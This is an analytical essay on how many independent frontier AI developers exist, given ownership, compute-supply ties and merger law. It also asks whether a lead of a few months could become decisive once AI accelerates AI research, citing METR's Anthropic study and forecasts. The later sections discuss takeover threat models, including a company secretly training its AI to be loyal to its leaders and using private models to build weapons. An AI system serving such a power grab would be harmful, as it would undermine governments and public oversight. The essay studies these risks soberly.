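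Dependence between developers often runs in only one direction. Google rents chips to Anthropic and could stop, but Anthropic supplies nothing that Google DeepMind needs to train its models.

### What an objector could do

A majority owner can replace a company's managers, so a developer and its majority owner are a single actor. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI all belong to larger companies and could not keep operating against their parent companies' wishes. Two labs with the same majority owner would count as one developer, even if their staff and models were separate.

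A minority stake gives an investor a share of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, a say in some decisions. An investor with no votes and no board seat can't order a developer to stop, but it may still have some influence, because a developer that expects to need more of its money has a reason not to annoy it. The stake also gives an investor that competes with the developer less to gain from beating it.

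Board members can do more, because they usually approve budgets and can dismiss the chief executive. They also learn the company's plans. US Federal Trade Commission staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. According to their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Companies that share a director would find it hard to prepare secretly to resist each other.

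An objector has the most direct power over a developer when it rents the developer its compute. The owner of a data centre could cut off a customer at once, while a court might take months to decide whether the contract allowed it. The threat is more believable if the owner would lose little by carrying it out. One cloud company in the FTC study expected to recover its costs if its AI partner ran out of money, because it could rent the chips to others or use them itself.

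Changing cloud providers is slow and expensive. Anthropic had publicly reported commitments to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. A developer that has adapted its software to one supplier's chips must also redo some of that work to use another's. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from launching a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud.

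A chip maker has less immediate power over a developer than a landlord does, because installed chips keep working. If Nvidia refused to sell any more chips, its customers would lose future growth. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. If a developer growing that fast got no new chips for a year, it would end the year with about a quarter of the compute it had planned.

Some developers improve their models through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. A company that has done this keeps its gains even if the original developer objects, but the leader could keep its next model private. A follower that relies heavily on distillation may therefore be able to use a near-frontier model without being able to build the one after it. Distillation can also happen between partners. The FTC found that at least one cloud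 company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

Joint commitments don't remove a developer's independence unless someone can enforce them. A company that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could break its promises and go on training models. (Several companies might still choose to slow down together, which is a separate question from whether any of them could refuse.)

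### How merger law draws the line

Competition regulators have to answer a similar question when they decide whether a deal has turned two companies into one. British law recognises three levels of control, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, applied to OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they are:

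- **Material influence:** the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control:** the ability to determine the company's policy in practice.
- **A controlling interest:** outright legal control.

Policy here means a company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve its commercial goals. The CMA looks at how a relationship works in practice as well as at the contract, and it treats a supplier that a company depends on as a possible source of influence or control.

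The European Union's merger regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company through shares, contracts or any other means. An investor without a majority can have decisive influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Under the European Commission's guidance, economic dependence can also amount to control when an important long-term supply contract is combined with a structural link, such as a shareholding. Google and Amazon each have both kinds of tie with Anthropic, but under the guidance these amount to control only if they give the investor decisive influence.

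A merger regulator's finding that one company doesn't control another is useful evidence that the two are independent, but it isn't conclusive. Regulators ask whether an investor can steer a company's day-to-day commercial policy. A supplier with little say over that policy might still be able to halt a training run in an emergency. Conversely, an investor with a lot of influence over which products a developer sells might have none over its research.

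### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA spent 15 months reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and read both companies' internal documents. By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had been its exclusive supplier of compute, but it couldn't appoint a director to OpenAI's board.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts were unreliable evidence of OpenAI's independence. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. It later described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. The CMA removed the list of inputs from its published decision to protect commercial secrets.

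OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the closest thing to a practical test of its independence from Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, with less than an hour's notice to Microsoft, but could not make the decision last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and a large majority of the staff threatened to accept. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them, since staff and executives had also put pressure on the board.

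The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control over compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive position as OpenAI's compute supplier. It kept the right to match other suppliers' offers for new capacity and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's service to software developers. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute.

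OpenAI has become more independent since then. When it reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the new for-profit company. By 2026 OpenAI's main computing suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft owns the chips at two of OpenAI's three largest known operating sites, and Oracle owns them at the third. If OpenAI is the main user of all three, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Microsoft supplies a little over half of their combined power capacity. An objection from Microsoft would seriously damage OpenAI but probably not stop it.

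Treating Microsoft and OpenAI as one developer wouldn't change the count, because Microsoft isn't one of the five developers with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks that the AI labs at Google and Meta are much more advanced than Microsoft's own. The partnership might even have added a rival, because Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed that the company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

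### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), finding that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and any loans it converted would also become non-voting shares. Google had no right to a board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic could also buy compute from other companies and sell its models through them.

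The law firm Weil notes that the CMA gave particular weight to the supply and distribution agreements not being exclusive. The East Anglian Daily Times reports that Anthropic described itself as an independent company after the decision.

The CMA's clearance of Amazon's $4 billion partnership with Anthropic on 27 September 2024 is weaker evidence that the two companies are independent. Hervé's *CMA clears Amazon's partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review* links the outcome to a test of the companies' shares of supply in the UK, which doesn't show whether Amazon could stop Anthropic. Hervé was one of the economists who advised Amazon on the case.

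Both decisions are now about two years old, and Anthropic uses far more rented compute than it did then. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later. This compute came mainly from Amazon and Google.

By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures, Google could have taken away at most about 58% of Anthropic's compute, and probably a good deal less. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents in Amazon's own Trainium chips. The remaining 490,000 to 690,000 would have come from all other sources, including Nvidia chips that Amazon rented out.

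Amazon could do more damage to Anthropic than Google could, since the two Amazon campuses alone provided between 42% and 59% of Anthropic's compute. But Amazon has less reason to want Anthropic to fail, because its own AI lab is well behind the frontier. Google has a competing lab and the power to take back chips. Anthropic's tie with Google therefore matters more to a count of rivals, even though it is probably smaller.

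### SpaceX, Nvidia and the web of suppliers

Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026. The roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 1 site would make up about 19% of Anthropic's compute if they were the only addition to its December 2025 total. SpaceX's real share is probably lower because Anthropic was expanding quickly elsewhere, although it also rents part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. SpaceX could take this capacity back for its own lab, SpaceXAI, but it would then lose $15 billion a year in rent.

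Google depends on SpaceX much less. SpaceX was due to rent Google 280,000 H100-equivalents from October, equal to less than 6% of the 5 million that Google owned at the end of 2025.

Companies that supply a competitor may have a motive to cut it off. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of research by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, warns that large technology companies could limit rival developers' access to cloud computing or data. The danger grows if the supplier's own models become good enough to take over the customer's business.

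Nvidia owns stakes in several of its customers. It took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, and in November 2025 it said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion in the same announcement, so Nvidia and Microsoft have each backed the two developers with the highest ECI scores in August 2026. Stakes like these could make an investor less keen to see the two compete hard, but they don't let the investor stop either developer.

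Nvidia's influence comes mostly from deciding who gets scarce chips. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia, while Google mostly uses its own chips, and Trainium chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's capacity in late 2025. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would therefore hurt OpenAI much more than Google. Nvidia could also lose revenue by cutting OpenAI off. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia stated that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers, and Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI.

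Some suppliers serve several developers. CoreWeave has deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google rents compute to both Anthropic and Meta. A supplier's bankruptcy, or a cyber attack on it, could slow several rivals at the same time. A disruption at TSMC could do the same, since its factories make most advanced AI chips.

### Several developers under one government

Chinese developers are separate companies, but their government might be able to command them all at once. Epoch AI notes that its "China" category of chip owners covers companies based in mainland China and does not imply that the state owns the chips. However, Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and private Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse a direct order.

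Treating the Chinese developers as one has little effect on the count. If the state directed five equal-sized Chinese developers together, the effective number of developers, including the five American ones, would fall only from 6.0 to 5.4. The combined group would also be a stronger rival than any of its members alone, because it would have about as much compute as Meta's lab.

The same reasoning applies to the United States. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put certain government orders first. If the US government could direct all five American developers, and the Chinese government all the Chinese ones, there would be two actors, with 86% and 14% of the compute, and the effective number would be 1.3. This is the right count for judging the risk that a government misuses AI, but it is too low for judging the risk that a company does, because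 American developers compete with one another and the government could help to stop any of them.

### Recounting the developers

Merging two developers raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 25.8% and Anthropic 19.4% of the compute that the five American developers used. Treating them as one gives

HHI = 0.222 + 2 × 0.258 × 0.194 ≈ 0.322

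and the effective number falls from 4.5 to 3.1.

Economists have a measure for ties that are weaker than a merger. The modified HHI, which Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop developed in 2000, adds an amount that depends on who owns and who controls each company. If the owner of company i holds a fraction β of company j and has no control over it, then

modified HHI = HHI + β × sᵢ × sⱼ

The CMA left the size of Google's stake in Anthropic out of its published decision. If the stake were 15%, the modified HHI would be 0.229 and the effective number would be 4.4. At 25%, the effective number would be 4.3. By this measure, a non-voting stake hardly changes the count.

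Control makes a much bigger difference. If Google held 15% of Anthropic and controlled it, β in the formula would become β + 1/β, and the effective number would fall to 1.8, lower than after a full merger. Google would have a stronger incentive to hold Anthropic back than if it owned the whole company, because it would bear only 15% of Anthropic's losses while receiving all of DeepMind's gains.

The modified HHI is designed to predict how ownership affects price competition, and it doesn't include a supplier's power to switch off a customer's computers. A more relevant calculation counts the compute that Google could take back from Anthropic as Google DeepMind's. If that were 690,000 H100-equivalents, the most that Epoch AI's figures allow, Anthropic would keep 500,000 and the effective number would be 3.8. If it were half as much, the effective number would be 4.2.

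The next table compares these treatments. All the rows use compute from December 2025, although SpaceX did not agree to rent to Anthropic until May 2026.

| How the ties count | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 4.5 |
| Google holds a non-voting 15% of Anthropic (modified HHI) | 4.4 |
| Google takes back as much of Anthropic's compute as it could have supplied | 3.8 |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic merged | 3.8 |
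| Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged | 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged | 2.4 |
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta merged | 1.7 |
| All five merged | 1.0 |

Google's minority stake in Anthropic and its cloud contract with the company don't justify treating Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one developer. Counting them as one assumes that Google could direct all of Anthropic's compute, but Google supplied at most 58%. Google also had no voting rights and no board seat when the CMA investigated, and Anthropic has added suppliers since. A fair count would lie between 3.8 and 4.4, and I would not read much into the difference.

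Merging every pair with a cloud contract would also be absurd. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents it to Anthropic and Google, so those four would count as one developer. CoreWeave's contracts would add OpenAI to the group, even though the five companies compete fiercely and no single company could stop them all.

Google's computing capacity is a stronger reason for concern than its stake in Anthropic. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used fewer than half of them. If Google gave DeepMind all its running chips, including those that Anthropic rented, DeepMind would have nearly as much compute as the other four developers combined, and the effective number of developers would be about 3.2. Google would have to sacrifice much of its cloud and advertising business to do this, so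 it is unlikely to happen except in a serious contest, which is when the count matters.

### When dependence makes power easier to check

The opposing view is that a developer's dependence on other companies can help keep decisions reversible. If Anthropic's leaders began using its models to seize power, Amazon and Google could each withdraw much of the compute those models run on, faster than a rival could build a better model. A developer that owned all its chips would be harder to stop. On this view, counting dependent developers as one makes the world look more dangerous when their dependence has made it safer.

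This is correct but incomplete, because whether a supply contract helps depends on which company misbehaves. Google's power over Anthropic would be a check if Anthropic were the threat, but if Google were the threat, the same contract would let it weaken one of the companies best placed to resist. The next table shows the main known supply ties for each developer.

| Developer | Outside suppliers of its compute | Rivals that it or its parent supplies |
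|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | None known |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave | None known |
| Google DeepMind | SpaceX (a small part of Google's compute) | Anthropic, Meta |
| Meta | Google, CoreWeave (probably a small part) | None known |
| SpaceXAI | None known | Google, Anthropic |

It is somewhat reassuring that outside suppliers have the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best-scoring models in August 2026. Google and SpaceX would be more worrying leaders, because they own most of the chips their labs use and can take compute away from rivals.

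A supplier also has to be willing to act, and cutting off a large customer would cost it revenue and, if it is a shareholder, part of its investment. Known uses of this kind of power have been commercial. In 2023, for example, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, though the CMA didn't publish Microsoft's response. This is evidence that suppliers can influence developers, but not that they would use their influence to protect the public.

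A compute supplier is less able to check a developer that has many other suppliers. If Amazon provides half of Anthropic's compute, it can halve that compute on its own, but if four companies each provide a quarter, two would have to act together to do the same. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Owning its chips would make Anthropic a more independent rival to Google, but it would also leave fewer companies able to shut Anthropic down.

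## What could a lead of a few months let one developer do?

No developer's public models have led by more than about seven months since early 2025. Some researchers think a lead of that length could one day let a company overpower governments, because AI systems may do most of the work of improving AI. If they are right, a developer three months behind could go from a serious rival to no match for the leader within a year, even though the count of developers stayed the same.

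### How a lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" whoever is in the lead "to achieve complete world domination".

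Bostrom wanted to know how far ahead the first project would be when its AI began to improve quickly. As a guide, he compared past races for strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons, satellites and missiles. The next table gives dates for some such races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
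| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Less than a month |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of each gap depends on which achievement is counted. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. If we count the first full two-stage Soviet design instead, in November 1955, the gap was three years. Still, a second country usually followed within a few months or years, and Bostrom expected something similar for AI.

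Whether a lead of a few months is decisive depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls this transition the takeoff. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together, but if it takes days, the first project will finish before the second starts. In his example of the middle case, which lasts a year, the leader needs nine months to reach the point where its system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach a strong form of superintelligence. A follower that starts six months later reaches the self-improvement point in month 15, three months after the leader reached superintelligence.

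Many people who expected gradual progress took comfort from this, since rivals seemed to have time to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, challenged them in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that in a soft takeoff, which he described as something like the Industrial Revolution but many times faster, a lead of a year or so could be worth decades of ordinary progress, especially if the leader kept its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo later reviewed the post, called one of its key arguments importantly flawed, offered a revised version, and recommended against including the post in a collection of the best writing from that year.

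The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a lead stays the same length in calendar time while everything else speeds up. If faster research also speeds up copying and catching up, the lead could shrink as quickly as progress accelerates.

### What three months are worth

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR applies the argument to today's companies. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead around when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors', though she says this depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

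The calculation behind this is simple. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months later, and the leader now advances m times as fast as it used to. The gap between them, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is

gap = m × L

A three-month lead equals three months of progress at the old pace if the pace stays the same, six months if it doubles, and thirty months if it becomes ten times as fast.

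When the leader first speeds up tenfold, it is three months ahead. Over the next three months it makes 30 months of old-pace progress while the follower makes three, so the gap grows to 3 + 30 − 3 = 30 months. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing.

This assumes that the follower speeds up exactly three months after the leader, which is roughly right if each company's research speeds up when its own best model becomes good enough. But if both companies use the same tools, perhaps bought from a third company, they would speed up on the same day. The follower would still be three months behind at the old pace, but at ten times that pace it would cover the same distance in nine days, so the lead would be less valuable.

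The worst case for rivals is that only the leader speeds up. The gap then grows for as long as the difference in pace lasts:

gap after t months = L + (m − 1) × t

The table compares the three cases, starting from a three-month lead. All the gaps are in months of progress at the old pace.

| New pace | Both speed up on the same day | Follower speeds up three months later | Only the leader speeds up, after a year |
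|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 times | 3 | 30 | 111 |

The leader might be the only developer to speed up its research if its rivals lacked the chips to run many AI researchers, or if it kept its best model to itself while they relied on weaker ones. If it doubled its pace for a year and no rival did, it would get further ahead than if its rivals doubled theirs a few months later.

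The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a lead of three months is 3.5 points, six months is 7 points and thirty months is 35 points. As a rule of thumb, every five points double the length of task a model can complete. With leads of three, six and thirty months, the leader's model could therefore handle tasks about 1.6, 2.6 and 128 times as long as the follower's. The last figure extends the rule far beyond the models it was based on, so only its rough size is meaningful.

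### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress has sped up comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and it published its report on 5 November. Four METR researchers did the work, according to Mother Jones. Citing METR's text, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and compute, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

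Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based the estimate partly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, where its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

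The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

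METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and rarely made fully independent contributions. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered quickly and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

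Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

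METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access, and during the project Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. These are reasons for caution, though a report written to please Anthropic would probably not have concluded that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes that phrase from METR.

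The published scores can also be read as showing a smaller speedup. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs tend to give a one-time jump. After accounting for that jump, progress since October 2025 has been about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but readers cannot confirm it.

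Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than its rivals had tuned theirs. The first possibility matters for a count of rivals because a company that is catching up makes the frontier more equal, at least until it passes the leader.

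OpenAI's figures suggest a milder acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI has progressed at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates the change a little.

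If Anthropic had doubled a pace of 14 points a year while OpenAI gained 16.4, the gap between them would have moved in Anthropic's favour by about a point a month. Public scores don't show such a steady shift, since the lead changed hands twice between the spring and September. Part of the difference could be in unreleased models, but nothing in the public record suggests that only one company has sped up.

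Even if METR's estimate is right, it does not make present leads decisive, though further acceleration could. At twice the old pace, a two-month lead equals four months of earlier progress, or a little under 5 points on the ECI, which is less than OpenAI's lead in the spring of 2026.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's twofold speed-up and 80% share to calculate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the share applies to the speed-up proportionally, 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74.) They calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

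All six authors now think that what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. Kokotajlo, previously the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

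They based the 2027 date on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's record of how much research its AI automates gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity suggest mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a smaller AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

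These routes are much less independent than their number suggests, because several start from METR's estimate and most of the rest rely on data from Anthropic. The authors name METR's report as the biggest single influence, and warn that they wrote quickly and that their analysis of where the old model went wrong is highly preliminary.

That old model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong. Someone who can't see the redacted evidence has reason to choose a figure in between, such as 1.4 times the old pace. If 80% of that speed-up were due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old one, which is much closer to what the forecasters had expected.

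### Doubts about the speed of research

Test scores can rise faster than a model's ability to do useful work. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks their researchers gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. These figures include an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The rule of thumb that links ECI scores to task length gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

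A fixed shortfall would only delay the jump to ten times the pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, AI would make it up in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the shortfall is growing, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the jump might be very far off. But four months is a short record, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

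Agents' results on longer tasks look better at a lower standard of success. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

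AI research also involves waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that overall progress probably won't keep up with the rise in code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks. A formula that engineers use for computer systems (Amdahl's law) shows how strong this limit can be. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

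overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose Anthropic's staff were right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, and AI makes the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Then AI would be speeding up about 45% of the work. Even if that 45% took no time at all, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to make 98% of the work, including the experiments, 12 times as fast.

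The formula underestimates the possible speedup because it treats the slow part as fixed. Better AI could design experiments that need fewer chips or choose experiments more wisely, and p can rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work. METR looked for limits in compute, data and algorithms and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

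According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. If a company's acceleration comes from spending, rivals with similar budgets could match it, and it would end when investors stopped paying.

### From better software to power

A company with a far better model would still need a way to use it against others. Attacking networks, manipulating markets or producing propaganda requires only computers, so a lead could matter there within weeks. Other methods require factories, weapons or people who will follow orders.

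Cotra describes two routes. In the first, police forces and the military come to depend on one company's AI because nothing else can defend against AI of that strength. The company has secretly trained that AI to be loyal to the company's leaders. In the second, the company keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to develop advanced weapons that could threaten the US military. She calls the second route plausible but doesn't estimate how long it would take.

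Production slows the second route, but it also slows any rival's reply. Suppose a new weapon takes 18 months to put into production, and the follower is three months behind in designing it. If the follower's design is as good and it can build as fast, the leader has working weapons in month 18 and the follower in month 21. The leader still has three months alone with the weapon, but everyone else has had 18 months to notice the factory, since large plants are hard to hide. The next section covers how rivals and governments might use that time.

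The first route needs customers, which makes the company visible and reduces its need for factories. Armies and police forces also buy slowly, so a three-month lead is unlikely to make a state dependent on a single supplier unless the threat driving the state to buy is already severe.

### When a lead turns into economic dominance

Economic strength is a slower route to power, and it may not require an attack. Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the think tank RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, widening income gaps until the follower has no policy that could restore the balance. Only a large outside shock can then end the advantage. He treats it as a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

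His model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks how much better the leader's AI is, how much more widely its economy uses AI, and how much more hardware it has. Better AI encourages wider use. Wider use gives experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware.

When hardware is plentiful, the first two of these gaps are enough to show how a lead can grow. Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in use. Without its constant terms, this part of the model is

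rate of change of x = λₓ × x + β × z

rate of change of z = ρ × x + λ_z × z

A negative λ means that the gap tends to close by itself, for example because rivals copy. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ how much better AI encourages use. If both λs are negative, the gaps still grow without end whenever

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year without the other, so that λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year.

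With these made-up numbers, the gaps double about every seven years. That illustrates Sytsma's distinction between two kinds of advantage. When AI directly speeds up AI research, the technology gap reinforces itself and can widen quickly. An advantage can also build through use and investment without that speedup, and the follower then has more opportunity to delay or avoid it. He finds that the follower's actions work much better while the gap is small, whatever its cause.

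Sytsma finds, across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, that in some runs the lead fades as technology spreads, while in others a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. The same lead can end either way, so its length in months is a poor guide to the outcome by itself. He recommends watching how fast AI use is growing, how heavily the leader invests in hardware, and how much use improves the models, none of which a count of developers measures.

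The model fits rivalry between countries better than rivalry between companies. A developer sells to customers worldwide, including its rivals' customers, so much of the benefit of its AI goes to other people. A company that kept its best model private would also lose the experience and income that the slower route depends on, which weakens Cotra's second scenario unless private research alone moves very fast. Sytsma also assumes that advanced AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably and control it. He presents the results as patterns that hold under those conditions, not as precise forecasts.

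### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, a lead of 49 months. This did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, which the Americans and British then supplied by air. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or could have reached, a decisive military advantage in those years. American leaders never used their lead to try to rule the world, and in 1946 they proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

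The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, because producing plutonium and enriched uranium was slow. It had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. Destroying Soviet cities would not have given the United States control of Soviet territory, and many Americans would have opposed an unprovoked attack. Similarly, an AI company that gets a capability a few months before its rivals should still be far from having enough of it, and even further from being willing to use it.

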